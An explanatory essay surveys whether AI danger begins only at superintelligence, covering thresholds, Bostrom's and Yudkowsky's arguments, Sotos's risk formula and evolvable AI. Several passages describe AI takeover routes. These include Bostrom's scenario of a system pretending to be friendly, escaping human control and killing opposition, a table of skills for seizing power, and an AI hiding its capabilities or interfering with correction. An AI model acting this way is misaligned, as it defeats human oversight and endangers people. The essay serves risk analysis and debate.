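# Does danger from AI begin only at superintelligence?

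## The question and its terms

Researchers who fear that artificial intelligence (AI) could do grave harm to humanity disagree about when the danger starts. Many tie it to the arrival of machines more intelligent than people. Others expect serious danger well before that, and the biologists among them cite the rabies virus, which has no brain. Its genome has about 12,000 letters and encodes five major proteins, according to the medical review *Biological barriers underlying the extremely high fatality of symptomatic rabies*, and the disease kills an estimated 59,000 people a year. Another review, *Breaking the Silent Barrier*, reports that mortality approaches 100% once symptoms appear. *Evolvable AI* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026), written by two biologists and an AI researcher, warns of AI systems that evolve as organisms do. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, the institute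 of one of the three, drew the comparison with rabies in its announcement, *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, to show that one organism can harm or manipulate another without being more intelligent. If the comparison holds, AI could endanger humanity without being more intelligent than people.

One objection is that rabies kills people but has never come close to wiping out humanity, and that wound washing and prompt vaccination stop most cases before the disease develops. Whether the example counts depends on which harm we mean and what we mean by a threshold.

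### Terms

The usual definition of superintelligence, from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, is an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. A system that only matches people does not qualify, and neither does one that far outperforms them in just a few fields. John Sotos, a physician and retired US Air Force colonel, calls the second kind "savant" software in *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021). His examples range from a pocket calculator to a program that predicts how proteins fold. On his chart of 20 domains, an imaginary superintelligence outperforms people in 17 and a savant does so in two. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, described something between Sotos's savant and his superintelligence when he said in September 2026 that his industry's models were "getting superhuman in many of their capabilities" (Axios, *Here's how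 AI could kill us all*, 2026).

Artificial general intelligence (AGI), a lower bar than superintelligence, is AI that matches or surpasses humans across nearly all cognitive tasks. Definitions vary in strictness. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research requires parity on all cognitive tasks, while McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, requires only that a system be as capable as people on a wide variety of them. Surveys of AI scientists have used a similar term, "high-level machine intelligence", for AI able to do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, prefers "powerful AI". His definition in *The Adolescence of Technology* includes skill beyond the most capable humans, but also several things other than intelligence, such as internet access, the ability to order materials and give people directions,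 and the independence to work for weeks on a task.

Intelligence itself may not lie on one scale. A viewpoint article in Communications of the ACM, a computing journal, argues that talk of machines overtaking people wrongly assumes a single scale like IQ, on which every species has a place and AI is gradually moving up. It was written not long after a program first beat a leading professional at Go, and its description of AI as expert in one narrow area and helpless elsewhere no longer fits the leading systems. Its objection to a single scale holds up better. If intelligence has many dimensions, AI will pass people on different ones in different years. It will then overtake us over a stretch of time rather than at a single moment, unless the last few dimensions matter far more than the rest.

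A system can also have properties that make it dangerous without being superintelligent. Its capability is what it can do in a given domain, such as finding software flaws or designing molecules. Its adaptability is its capacity to change in response to obstacles, either through its own learning or through selection across many copies. The philosopher Maarten Boudry notes in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that some computer viruses stay ahead of antivirus software by mutating their own code. These viruses show a crude form of adaptability with almost no intelligence.

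Social reach means the people, institutions and machines that a system can influence or act through. Sotos uses the related term "peripheral system" for whatever an intelligence acts through, such as weapons, laboratories, networks and even words. He gives the example of Stalin, whose brain was not a superintelligence but was connected to the Soviet security apparatus, which killed a million people in 1937 and 1938. Sotos remarks that the same brain could not have done this in Switzerland.

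### Where the picture of a single threshold came from

Alan Turing suggested in 1951 that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers and that people should expect them to take control, as Muehlhauser (2012) records in a timeline of early ideas in *AI Risk & Opportunity*. The statistician I. J. Good (1966), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, a paper that later writers usually date to 1965, imagined a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity, including designing machines. Such a machine would design better machines, leading to what Good called an "intelligence explosion". The process behind it, in which AI systems improve AI systems that then improve further ones, is now usually called recursive self-improvement. Good was hopeful about this, and his paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building the machine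 early. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge was much less hopeful. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, called the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence a point where "our models must be discarded", and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He traced the word "singularity" to John von Neumann, but noted that von Neumann seemed to have ordinary technical progress in mind. Vinge made superhuman intelligence the essence of the term. Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, gave the idea its present form and asked how people might arrange the starting conditions to survive an intelligence explosion.

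### Three claims about a threshold

A threshold is a level of some quantity at which danger begins or rises sharply. Someone who says that AI risk depends on a threshold of intelligence may mean that no grave danger exists below it (necessity), that danger rises sharply when AI reaches it (discontinuity), or that the threshold is the right point at which to act (policy). These claims are not equivalent, though people confuse them.

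Here *r*(*q*) is the yearly chance of disaster at a given level of some quantity *q*, such as the intelligence of the best AI system, and *T* is the threshold. The necessity claim is that *r*(*q*) stays close to zero for every *q* below *T*. The discontinuity claim is that *r* rises steeply as *q* passes *T*, which is compatible with *r* already being high below *T*. The policy claim is about what to do, so it also depends on how much warning there will be, how long safeguards take to build and what they cost.

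McAleese comes close to claiming necessity. In 2022 he judged that systems such as GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, were not a major source of existential risk because they lacked the broad understanding that a machine "might need" to carry out long plans or invent powerful technologies. This claim is hedged and does not cover lesser disasters. He is firmer about discontinuity. Following Bostrom, he distinguishes state risks, which accumulate for as long as humanity is exposed to them, as with asteroid strikes, from step risks, which come with a single event. He counts the first superintelligence as a step risk. In his account, the cumulative probability of disaster rises sharply when it appears and then levels off, either because disaster has struck or because a well-behaved superintelligence has removed the remaining dangers.

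Sotos shows how a person can accept one claim and reject the others. In his hypothetical graph, the risk from people equipped with savant software climbs for years to a high level. A superintelligence then appears and almost at once poses a risk of its own close to 100%. He therefore accepts that the danger from the machine itself jumps. But he denies that superintelligence is necessary for danger, since the risk was already high, and he denies the policy claim, since he would spend money on the human danger first. The total risk to humanity hardly rises in his graph, because a probability cannot exceed 100%. If people already had a 99% chance of ending civilisation within 20 years, a murderous superintelligence could add at most one percentage point. Sotos concedes that nobody knows the true shape of either curve, so the graph shows that his views are consistent with each other but is not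 evidence that the human risk is really so high.

Someone can reject the policy claim and still put the existential danger exactly where Bostrom puts it. In the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence*, Luke Muehlhauser, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI, expected human-level machines later than most AI scientists did. He wanted safety research to begin anyway, because he thought the research would take several decades. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) disagree with him about where danger begins, but they also oppose waiting for a threshold before acting. In *Reply to Boudry*, they appeal to the precautionary principle and argue that regulators should not wait until the risks of evolving AI become conspicuously imminent.

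### Which harm, and whether anyone intends it

A catastrophe is harm on a very large scale. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) gives the examples of several million deaths or a severe disruption of the global social and political order. The term "existential catastrophe" is much narrower. Bostrom's *Existential Risk* uses it for the premature extinction of intelligent life that began on Earth, or the permanent and drastic loss of that life's potential. A plague that killed 50 million people and then died out would be a catastrophe, but probably not an existential one.

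Not everyone uses the term this way. Sotos counts the collapse of civilisation as an "existential threat", and by collapse he means a profound loss of technology, for instance to a level where interstellar communication is impossible. If survivors rebuilt within a few centuries, Sotos would still count the collapse as existential, but Bostrom's definition would exclude it. When Sotos writes that savant software already brings existential risk, a reader using Bostrom's definition may therefore take this as a stronger claim than he made, and reject it.

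The cases also differ in whether anyone intends the harm. In misuse, someone uses AI to cause harm deliberately, as when a terrorist uses a model to develop a biological weapon. One source of unintended harm is misalignment, in which a system pursues aims that its developers or users did not intend. Muehlhauser worried about this kind of harm. He thought a machine was unlikely to hate people, but feared that it would drive them extinct as a side effect of using every available resource for some other goal.

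Danger can also come from plain error, which requires very little intelligence. The viewpoint in Communications of the ACM discusses the Strategic Defense Initiative, a 1983 American plan to destroy Soviet missiles with lasers just after launch. The system would have had to fire within seconds, without human involvement. The viewpoint's author was among the computer scientists who argued that a false alarm could start the war the system was meant to prevent; a moonrise and a flock of geese had already triggered earlier warning systems. Chin treats intent and competence as separate dimensions because a model may do harm by failing at something people want or by succeeding at something they don't want.

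Misuse and unintended action can be hard to tell apart. Suppose many users each choose and copy the AI systems that best hold people's attention. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry fear that such pressures could bring back "selfish" traits that developers had tried to remove. Boudry replies that the harm would still come from human purposes such as profit, as it does when tobacco companies design cigarettes to be addictive. He distinguishes this from blind selection, in which nobody chooses.

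Much of the apparent disagreement comes from people discussing different dangers. One person says that only a superintelligence could take the world from humanity against everyone's will. Another answers that a malicious biologist with good software could kill millions. Both claims can be true. The two people disagree if the second also says that systems short of superintelligence could take the world from humanity, or that the millions of deaths deserve attention first.

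### Thresholds in other quantities

Danger from AI may have a threshold that is not a level of intelligence. Epidemiologists use the reproduction number, *R*, which is the average number of new cases that each existing case produces before it ends. For software that copies itself, *R* is the average number of new copies that each copy makes before it is deleted. The number of copies grows if *R* is above 1 and shrinks if it is below 1. After 50 rounds of copying, 1,000 copies would become about five at *R* = 0.9 and about 117,000 at *R* = 1.1. A small change in how fast defenders delete copies could therefore move *R* from one side of 1 to the other, even if the software became no more intelligent. The number of copies may also matter, if there is some number beyond which defenders can no longer find them all.

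Müller, Steels and Szathmáry focus on evolvable AI, which they define as systems that can themselves undergo Darwinian evolution. Such systems must make copies of themselves with variations that later copies inherit. In a passage that Boudry quotes, they call AGI "an arbitrary threshold in cognitive capacity" and suggest that a more critical milestone may be the level of complexity at which such systems can evolve towards still greater complexity. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, want regulators to be able to measure the capacity to evolve. To answer the question "Can this system become a lineage?", they would have assessors check whether a system can replicate on its own, whether its prompts, memories or code persist from one copy to the next, how variation arises, what selects among the variants, and what access the system has to browsers, cloud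 computing or robots.

Society's dependence on machines could have a threshold as well, at the point where people can no longer do without a system and so can no longer switch it off. Sotos describes a version of this as "systems denial", the possible inability of today's civilisation to function without internet-connected systems. He cites the ransomware attacks that paralysed the shipping company Maersk in 2017 and the Colonial Pipeline in 2021, but calls the risk debatable because civilisation managed well enough in 1995. The rate at which AI improves AI might also have a critical value, above which growth reinforces itself and below which it fades.

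There may also be no sharp threshold in any quantity, and risk may simply rise as more people gain the means to do great harm.

Four positions dominate the debate. The first is that existential danger arrives with superintelligence, because only a superintelligent system could gain what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for one actor to achieve complete world domination. The second, the capability view, is that great skill in one or two dangerous domains, such as biology or computer intrusion, is enough, especially when people want to use it. The third, which stresses adaptation, is that danger depends on whether AI systems can copy themselves, vary and survive attempts to remove them, however limited each copy may be. The fourth, which stresses social reach, is that a system of modest intelligence becomes dangerous once enough people, institutions and machines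 act on its output.

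## The case for one decisive threshold

People who tie existential danger to superintelligence usually accept that lesser systems can do harm. They think humanity can recover from that harm, but not from a superintelligence that turned against it. The best-known statement of this view is still Bostrom's 2014 book. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the co-founder and the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Muehlhauser once led, take a harder line in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), their central claim is that people who build superhuman AI lose control of it by default. They mean the title literally, but a largely sympathetic review, *Book Review: If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, explains that it applies to superintelligence built under roughly present conditions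 and with roughly current techniques. The reviewer would add only the word "probably" before "dies".

The argument has four premises.

1. Below some level of capability, people can notice that an AI system has gone wrong, correct it and switch it off.
2. Above that level, a system whose aims conflict with ours can foresee people's countermeasures and defeat them.
3. AI may pass that level quickly, leaving people little time to learn.
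4. Nobody can correct a failure that happens above that level, so the first attempt has to succeed.

The argument also assumes that such a system's aims would probably conflict with ours. McAleese summarises Bostrom's reasons: high intelligence does not bring good goals with it; a meaningless goal, such as counting the digits of pi, is much easier to program than human flourishing; and almost any goal gives a system a reason to gather resources, which is what worried Muehlhauser. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, doubts that advanced systems must behave this way. She imagines AI systems that plan and forecast to make Walmart profitable but never try to control everything, because they behave like someone doing that job. She also points out that nobody knows how close to human values is close enough. If she is right, disaster is less likely once the threshold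 is crossed. The threshold could still exist, because it depends on whether people could stop a hostile system, not on how often systems are hostile.

### Decisive strategic advantage

Most leads fall short of a decisive strategic advantage. A country with the world's best army lacks such an advantage if its rivals together could still defeat or deter it.

Katja Grace, who wrote the counterarguments above, also ran a reading group on Bostrom's book. Her summary in *Superintelligence 8* (2014) lists six skills that Bostrom thinks would be especially important to an AI trying to take control of the world.

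| Skill | What the AI could use it for |
|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | Raising its own intelligence |
| Strategizing | Reaching distant goals and overcoming opposition |
| Social manipulation | Escaping human control, winning support and steering what people do |
| Hacking | Stealing hardware, money and infrastructure; escaping human control |
| Technology research | Creating military force, surveillance or space transport |
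| Economic productivity | Making money to spend on taking over |

Bostrom calls these "superpowers", and says a system has one only if its skill substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of civilisation. Being a better hacker than any person would not be enough if the world's security teams, with all their tools, could still keep the system out. If defenders have strong AI systems of their own, a new system must be stronger still to qualify.

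His takeover scenario has four phases. First, researchers build a "seed" AI that becomes more and more helpful in improving itself. It then takes over most of that work and brings about an intelligence explosion, perhaps gaining whichever superpowers it still lacks. Next it prepares in secret by making a long-term plan, pretending to be friendly and, if necessary, escaping human control. Finally it acts openly, perhaps starting by killing people to remove opposition.

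Bostrom also describes a much lower threshold. He imagines an actor that is patient, wary of existential risks, internally united and free of opponents, and asks what abilities it would need to eventually take over much of the reachable universe. He thinks human intelligence would be enough, but people lack unity and freedom from rivals. This suggests that an AI would come to dominate by escaping effective opposition, and that great intelligence matters mainly as a way to do so.

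### General intelligence or a few skills?

An AI would not need all six skills at the start. In Bostrom's account, a system that was very good at AI research could build social skills for itself. A system that was good at making money could pay for research, and a good manipulator could persuade human researchers to do it. If a system can use one or two skills to acquire the rest, it could pass the critical level while still below people in most domains, when it would not yet be a superintelligence by Bostrom's definition.

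Yudkowsky's recent wording doesn't depend on general intelligence either. In *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (artificial superintelligence), Yudkowsky (2026) writes of surviving when "there is a quantity of machine capability around that can kill you". This covers all the AI systems in the world together and compares them with human defences.

People who put the threshold at superintelligence can answer that the skills will arrive more or less together. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio offers support for this in *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, where he argues that a machine able to learn as well as a person would soon surpass people generally. As a computer, it could also copy itself onto every machine it had access to, pool what the copies had learned and read the whole internet fairly quickly. These advantages apply to learning of any kind, so they should raise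 most skills. But hacking, say, could still pass the critical level years before strategy did.

The computer scientist Ernest Davis doubts that a large gain in intelligence must bring a large gain in power. Bostrom compares a superintelligence's relation to people with a person's relation to a mouse, but Davis asks, "what if it is like the relation of an elephant to a mouse?"

Sotos has a different reply to Bostrom, who thinks a superintelligence could foresee and evade every defence people devise. Sotos grants that a machine might become superintelligent within minutes and immediately have a plan nobody could resist. But it might still have to wait for seven billion doses of vaccine-resistant smallpox, or for radio transmitters every 1,000 feet across the world. During this wait, which he calls a "vulnerability window", people who had prepared could still stop the plan. He therefore wants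 to limit the tools a new superintelligence could reach. His model is the decades of American work on safeguards against unauthorised nuclear launches.

Sotos is right that a system can be superintelligent before it is invulnerable. But in Bostrom's scenario the AI prepares in secret while it is still vulnerable, and people can't exploit a vulnerability they don't know about. In one version the AI designs a plague, then recruits or deceives people who obtain the supplies and make the microbe. Sotos's precautions would still help, because secure laboratories and weapons slow down an attacker whether or not anyone has noticed the attack.

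### Why lesser failures count as recoverable

Testing often misses flaws even in weak systems. The company Epic made a tool that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* explains that the tool relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. That helped it in testing but not in use, where a warning has to come before the doctor acts. Developers also failed to catch an early Bing chatbot's tendency to behave erratically in long conversations.

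Neither product could resist correction once people saw the problem. These cases support a modest version of the first premise, in which people correct weak systems largely by watching them fail. Yudkowsky and Soares would agree, and they are worried because people can't learn from a failure that kills everyone.

"Recoverable" describes humanity as a whole, so even a plague that killed millions would count. Such a disaster might at least serve as a warning. *Will there be warning shots?*, on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book, takes no firm view on whether such events will happen, but says that humanity is not prepared to take full advantage of them. One reason it gives is that engineers grow AI systems rather than craft them, so nobody can analyse in detail what went wrong inside one. *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk* looks at AI-caused pandemics, military uses and cyberattacks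 on critical infrastructure, and concludes that quite plausibly no warning shot will produce an adequate response.

### How fast and how sharp

Forecasters have disagreed about how much time would pass between human-level AI and superintelligence. In a 2014 survey that McAleese cites, the median expert gave a 10% chance that superintelligence would follow within two years of AI able to do most human jobs, and a 75% chance that it would follow within 30 years. The survey is old, but it shows that most experts then did not expect a sudden leap.

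Steady progress can have abrupt results. *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, on the book's website, uses the example of nuclear fission, where a chain reaction dies out if each neutron produces slightly less than one new neutron.

The argument does not depend on a sudden leap, however. Yudkowsky rejects the idea that his warning assumes an AI that wins instantly. In May 1940, German battalions entered France one after another, but France had no time to rebuild its defences in between. Grace's outline of the basic case also allows for superhuman AI that gains control gradually by accumulating power and resources. The four premises require only a region where correction fails, and its boundaries may not be sharp.

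The speed of AI progress does change the odds of an AI takeover. A commenter on *The Problem*, an essay from MIRI, thinks a takeover would be about three times less likely if there were three years of near-human AGI before systems became obviously superintelligent.

Another commenter in the discussion below Yudkowsky's essay treats the matter as a problem in control theory. Control fails when a system goes off course faster than its controllers can bring it back. Let *W* be the time between the first sign of trouble and the point of no return, and *C* the time people need to notice the trouble, decide what to do and act. They can recover only if *C* is less than *W*. In 1940 French commanders expected Germany to need at least three days, and more probably a week, to cross the forested Ardennes, and they planned to move troops there in that time. They overestimated *W* and underestimated *C*.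 An AI could shorten *W* by acting faster than people can respond, and lengthen *C* by hiding what it can do or interfering with the means of correction.

If this picture is right, the critical level is the point where *C* begins to exceed *W*, and it depends on human institutions as well as on machines. Better monitoring would raise it, while handing more decisions to unmonitored AI systems would lower it, even if the systems became no more intelligent.

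### The first attempt

Bostrom wrote that people have one advantage over a superintelligence: "we get to make the first move". Yudkowsky worries that they may not get a second move. He compares the problem to launching a space probe, which nobody can reach to repair.

NASA built its Viking 1 lander to accept software updates by radio from Earth. In November 1982 engineers sent an update to improve how the lander managed its battery, and it accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna. The mistake cut the radio link they needed to correct it, and they never regained contact. A later probe, the $813 million Mars Observer, went silent three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars. The best guess is that fuel and oxidiser vapour leaked through a valve during the 11-month flight and exploded when the engine restarted. No test on Earth could have reproduced those conditions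 exactly.

Yudkowsky thinks AI poses a further difficulty that space probes do not. Humanity can be sure of surviving an experiment only if the AI being tested cannot kill everyone, and an AI that reasons correctly will know that it cannot. Trusting a man with ten dollars doesn't show whether he is honest enough to handle a billion, since a patient thief would return the ten. Good behaviour by weaker systems is therefore weak evidence of how stronger ones will behave.

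Several AI safety researchers think this undervalues what people can learn beforehand. The discussion below the 2026 essay quotes three of them, from remarks that predate it. Paul Christiano expects people to learn a lot about alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the aims people intend, through experiments and trial and error. Sam Marks suggests that AI systems may start deceiving people before they are good at it, which would give developers some chances to try again. Joe Carlsmith thinks developers might catch AI systems attempting to take over and learn from the attempts. Yudkowsky's defenders reply that he never denied that people can learn something, so the question is whether they can learn enough.

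Neither side has a way to measure that. One commenter complains that the essay shows only that making AI safe could be incredibly hard, a much weaker claim than Yudkowsky seems to hold. Another notes that Germany also had a single try in 1940 and its plan worked, so an attempt that nobody can repeat is not bound to fail. To get from "one try" to "everyone dies", Yudkowsky also relies on his claim that AI developers understand the thinking inside today's models far less well than NASA understood conditions in space. The comparison seems right to me, but it does not give a probability of disaster.

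The word "first" can also mislead. One commenter imagines a series of lethal asteroids that each need a new kind of defence, and new generations of AI above the critical level might be similar. If each generation independently had a 95% chance of going well, the chance of ten in a row going well would be only about 60%. A single success would be enough only if it left people, or a well-behaved superintelligence, able to deal with later failures.

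Some people hope that if one superintelligence went rogue, its rivals would stop it to protect the order they all lived under. Yudkowsky answers that this plan would also have to work the first time. He doubts that it would, because systems that clever could negotiate with one another and share the gains, and would have no reason to spare the Earth. His answer assumes that people do not know how to align any of them. If some of the systems did care about people, they would bargain for human survival.

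### Calls for a ban

If people cannot find the critical level by experiment without risking everyone, the safest policy is to stop well before it. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until the public strongly supports it and scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and controllably. In 2023 Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, and Akash Wasil proposed a treaty that would set a worldwide cap on the computing power anyone may use to develop an AI system. Computing power is only a rough stand-in for danger, and better algorithms let developers do more with the same amount. But inspectors can measure it, while nobody can measure how close a system is to escaping control.

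Yudkowsky titled an April 2026 essay *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*. People can support a ban without wanting it to last forever. Malo Bourgon, who heads MIRI, said on the Clearer Thinking podcast that a superintelligence people could steer and control might bring otherwise impossible abundance.

A reviewer for Lawfare, a website about law and national security, judges the central thesis of Yudkowsky and Soares's book unproven. The reviewer says the book leaves three questions open: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman system. The third question is the most awkward for a view that puts the decisive danger at one threshold, because weaker AI systems might do much of the research on alignment before then. They might also help start a war or a pandemic that left people less able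 to handle what came next.

The best answer to the review is that a ban does not require proof. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10% could still refuse to go ahead, because extinction is irreversible. This is a good argument for a ban, but not for the claim that grave danger begins only at superintelligence.

Delay may also leave people exposed to other threats that a well-behaved superintelligence could protect them from. McAleese guesses that each year of delay would lower the risk from superintelligence by about one percentage point, because researchers would have another year to work on alignment. Natural threats such as asteroids and supervolcanoes would add only about 0.0001 percentage points. His guess about alignment is very rough, and assumes that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have a 50% chance of causing disaster and that about 50 years of work would remove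 almost all of that risk. If all other threats together, including engineered diseases, added more than about one percentage point a year, he would favour speeding up.

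## The case that particular capabilities are enough

An intelligence that can neither communicate nor move anything can't hurt anyone, however clever it is. Sotos concludes from this that the danger lies in peripheral systems. One of his examples is Stalin's security apparatus, and others involve far less intelligence. The smallpox virus, which brought down the Aztec civilisation, has no brain, and snakes, which have tiny ones, kill about 100,000 people a year.

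Sotos lists 11 existential threats, including asteroids, nuclear weapons, engineered plagues and killer robots. Only one, weapons not yet invented, requires a superintelligence. The others already exist or, he assumes, could come from people using savant software. Bostrom imagines a superintelligence creating a plague, but Sotos thinks a malevolent person would do so first, using savant software for the design and existing techniques for the rest.

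Sotos compares Stalin's brain with and without the Soviet apparatus, but he doesn't consider a cleverer brain in charge of the same apparatus. A cleverer user might get far more out of one laboratory, or keep its work there secret for longer, and people who put the threshold at superintelligence expect this. His examples show that great harm doesn't require great intelligence, but not how much more harm great intelligence could do.

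### Dangerous people with better software

In March 1995, five men from the cult Aum Shinrikyo released a poisonous liquid on Tokyo subway trains, killing 13 people and seriously injuring 5,800. They did it to bring about the end of the world, according to *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023). The attack came nowhere near doing that. On the capability view, some groups already have the will to cause a catastrophe and lack only the skill, which AI could supply.

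Hendrycks and colleagues cite an estimate that 30,000 people have the talent, training and access to technology to create new pathogens. They argue that the chance of an engineered pandemic is proportional to this number, so AI assistants that gave 100 times as many people this ability would multiply the risk by 100. This assumes that the newcomers would be as competent as today's experts and as likely to attack. They might be less competent, since software may not replace years of laboratory practice, but more likely to attack, because few people who want to kill millions will spend ten years training for it.

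Sotos treats the design of a biological weapon as a search. A virus's genome is a long string of letters, and only a tiny fraction of the possible strings would be dangerous. Nobody could find one by trying them all, so the size of the search protects us. Software that predicts which candidates are worth testing makes the search smaller. Medical researchers already use such software to narrow their own searches. Early in the covid-19 pandemic, Oak Ridge National Laboratory ran a supercomputer for 24 hours to assess a billion chemical compounds as possible treatments.

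AI systems that design medicines can also be used to design poisons. Hendrycks and colleagues report that in 2022 researchers changed one such system to reward toxicity, and within six hours it had generated designs for 40,000 candidate chemical weapons. An attacker would still have had to make and deliver the chemicals.

AI can also help defenders, but Sotos expects them to stay behind. A microbe can spread before anyone has a vaccine, and a medicine has to be safe while a weapon does not. Hendrycks and colleagues give the example of the omicron variant of covid-19, which had infected a quarter of people in the United States and half of those in Europe 100 days after scientists detected and sequenced it.

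More recently, Transformer's *AI doesn’t need to be general to be dangerous* argues that a malicious expert needs only a model with strong biological skills, and that "a toddler with a gun can still be deadly." It predicts that the first society-wide harms will come from systems that are superhuman in one dangerous area and mediocre everywhere else. That description fits specialised biology models better than the leading general models, which Altman called superhuman in many of their capabilities. Transformer also concedes that some risks, such as loss of control, depend on AGI. Its argument is therefore mainly about misuse and the side effects of ordinary products, and doesn't address the danger that worries Bostrom and Yudkowsky most.

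### Sotos's formula

Sotos tries to measure how much danger a superintelligence would add to a world that already contains dangerous people. Suppose that *N* people are able to end civilisation, that each has the same chance *P* of doing so in any given year, and that they act independently. The chance that civilisation survives one year is (1 − *P*)ᴺ, and the chance that it survives *y* years is (1 − *P*)ᴺʸ. Setting the second expression equal to one half and solving for *y* gives the median survival time in years, where "ln" is the natural logarithm:

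median survival = ln(0.5) / (*N* × ln(1 − *P*))

Sotos supposes that 3,000 molecular biologists know how to end civilisation and that each has a one-in-a-million chance of doing it in a given year, which he thinks is probably too low. The median survival time is then 231 years. One more such person, or a superintelligence with the same yearly chance, shortens it by 28 days. With 30,000 such people, the median is 23 years and one more shortens it by less than seven hours. The loss from one extra actor shrinks with the square of the number of actors, so an extra actor matters less when more people can already end civilisation.

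Sotos also considers that a superintelligence might be far more dangerous than one biologist. He cites a 2008 survey in which researchers put the chance that a superintelligence would kill a billion people before 2100 at 5%. To be generous, he raises this to 5% a year, which is 50,000 times the figure for a biologist, and concludes that such a machine would be equal to 50,000 more people able to end civilisation. He doesn't calculate the resulting survival time, but the last column of this table shows it, using his formula.

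| People able to end civilisation, each with *P* = one in a million | Median survival | Loss from one more such person | Median survival after adding one actor with *P* = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 231 years | 28 days | 13 years |
| 30,000 | 23 years | Under 7 hours | 8.5 years |
| 180,000 | 3.9 years | 11 minutes | 3 years |

In the first row, the machine cuts the median from 231 years to about 13 and accounts for about 94% of the yearly risk. It begins to look unimportant only in the last row, where people would probably end civilisation within four years anyway. People who expect a hostile superintelligence to win would also put *P* much higher than 0.05, and at 0.9 the median in the first row falls to under four months.

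Sotos's figures for billionaires show the same effect. He considers the possibility that ending civilisation takes at least $1 billion, which 2,755 people and families have. If each has a one-in-a-million chance of doing it in any year, the median time until civilisation ends is 251 years. If just one of them has a 15% yearly chance instead, the median falls to 4.2 years. Sotos uses this to warn about people, but the arithmetic would be the same if the one with the 15% chance were an AI.

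Sotos would answer that 50,000 people able to end civilisation are more likely, and will come sooner, than software that wants to kill everyone. His case therefore depends on how many people can already do it. The figure of 180,000 is his count of people who published at least five papers on genetic techniques between 2008 and 2015. Most of them presumably have no idea how to end civilisation, and Sotos calls this part of his paper speculative. If all of them had been able to do it since 2015, each with a one-in-a-million chance per year of doing so, civilisation would have had only about a 14% chance of lasting until now, compared with about 97% if there had been 3,000 such people. Civilisation's survival is therefore evidence against the higher number, though it doesn't rule it out.

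### Independent people with fixed odds

The formula also assumes that one person's chance of ending civilisation doesn't depend on anyone else's. But nobody knows whether a microbe that could end civilisation is possible, and the answer is the same for every biologist. Suppose there is a 50% chance that it is impossible, and that if it is possible, each of the 3,000 has a two-in-a-million chance of releasing it each year. The average chance per person is still one in a million, but the chance of survival never falls below one half, so there is no median survival time. In this scenario, a superintelligence with some other way to end civilisation would add far more danger than another biologist would.

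One person's actions can also change how dangerous others are. A biologist who found and published a recipe would make many others dangerous at once. A failed attack might frighten governments into tightening their controls, which would lower every would-be attacker's chance of success.

*P* also changes from year to year. Hendrycks and colleagues retell an incident from the Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962, when US warships dropped small depth charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface. The crew had lost radio contact and didn't know whether a war had started. The captain and the political officer agreed to fire a nuclear torpedo. Vasili Arkhipov, the commander of the flotilla, happened to be aboard and talked the captain out of it. A constant yearly probability describes that week poorly, because each side's danger depended on what the other was doing.

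Sotos could drop the formula and still argue that society should act now to protect its laboratories and networks from dangerous people, but he would have to give up the claim that a superintelligence would hardly matter.

### Harm that nobody intends

Several writers argue that AI could also cause a catastrophe without a malicious user and without being superintelligent. In *Risks From General Artificial Intelligence Without an Intelligence Explosion*, the machine learning researcher Krakovna (2015) considered an intelligence explosion fairly likely but not inevitable. She expected general AI to pose an existential risk even if an explosion were impossible.

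One of Krakovna's reasons is that machines can satisfy an instruction in ways nobody wanted. She describes a program that was supposed to evolve a circuit that produced a regular oscillating signal, but instead evolved a makeshift radio that picked up the signal from nearby computers. A more powerful system could find much more harmful shortcuts, and might do so even if it understood what people really want. Krakovna points out that people understand why they evolved a taste for sugar and eat sweets anyway. She also expects a general AI with internet access to be able to hack thousands of computers and copy itself onto them.

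Slower progress does not reassure her much. If AI took months or even years to pass human level, governments and universities might still respond too late.

Krakovna's argument doesn't require an intelligence explosion, but the danger she describes still begins only with general AI, which she defines as AI able to perform most tasks that humans can. She expects companies and governments to keep improving such systems until they reach physical limits, which she thinks are probably above human intelligence in many respects. She therefore disagrees with Bostrom mostly about how fast AI will improve.

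Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, asks for less. He is concerned with systems that have three properties:

- **Advanced capability:** the system outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that bring significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, military strategy, engineering or persuasion.
- **Agentic planning:** it makes and carries out plans in pursuit of objectives, using models of the world.
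- **Strategic awareness:** those models represent, with reasonable accuracy, what would follow from gaining and keeping power over people.

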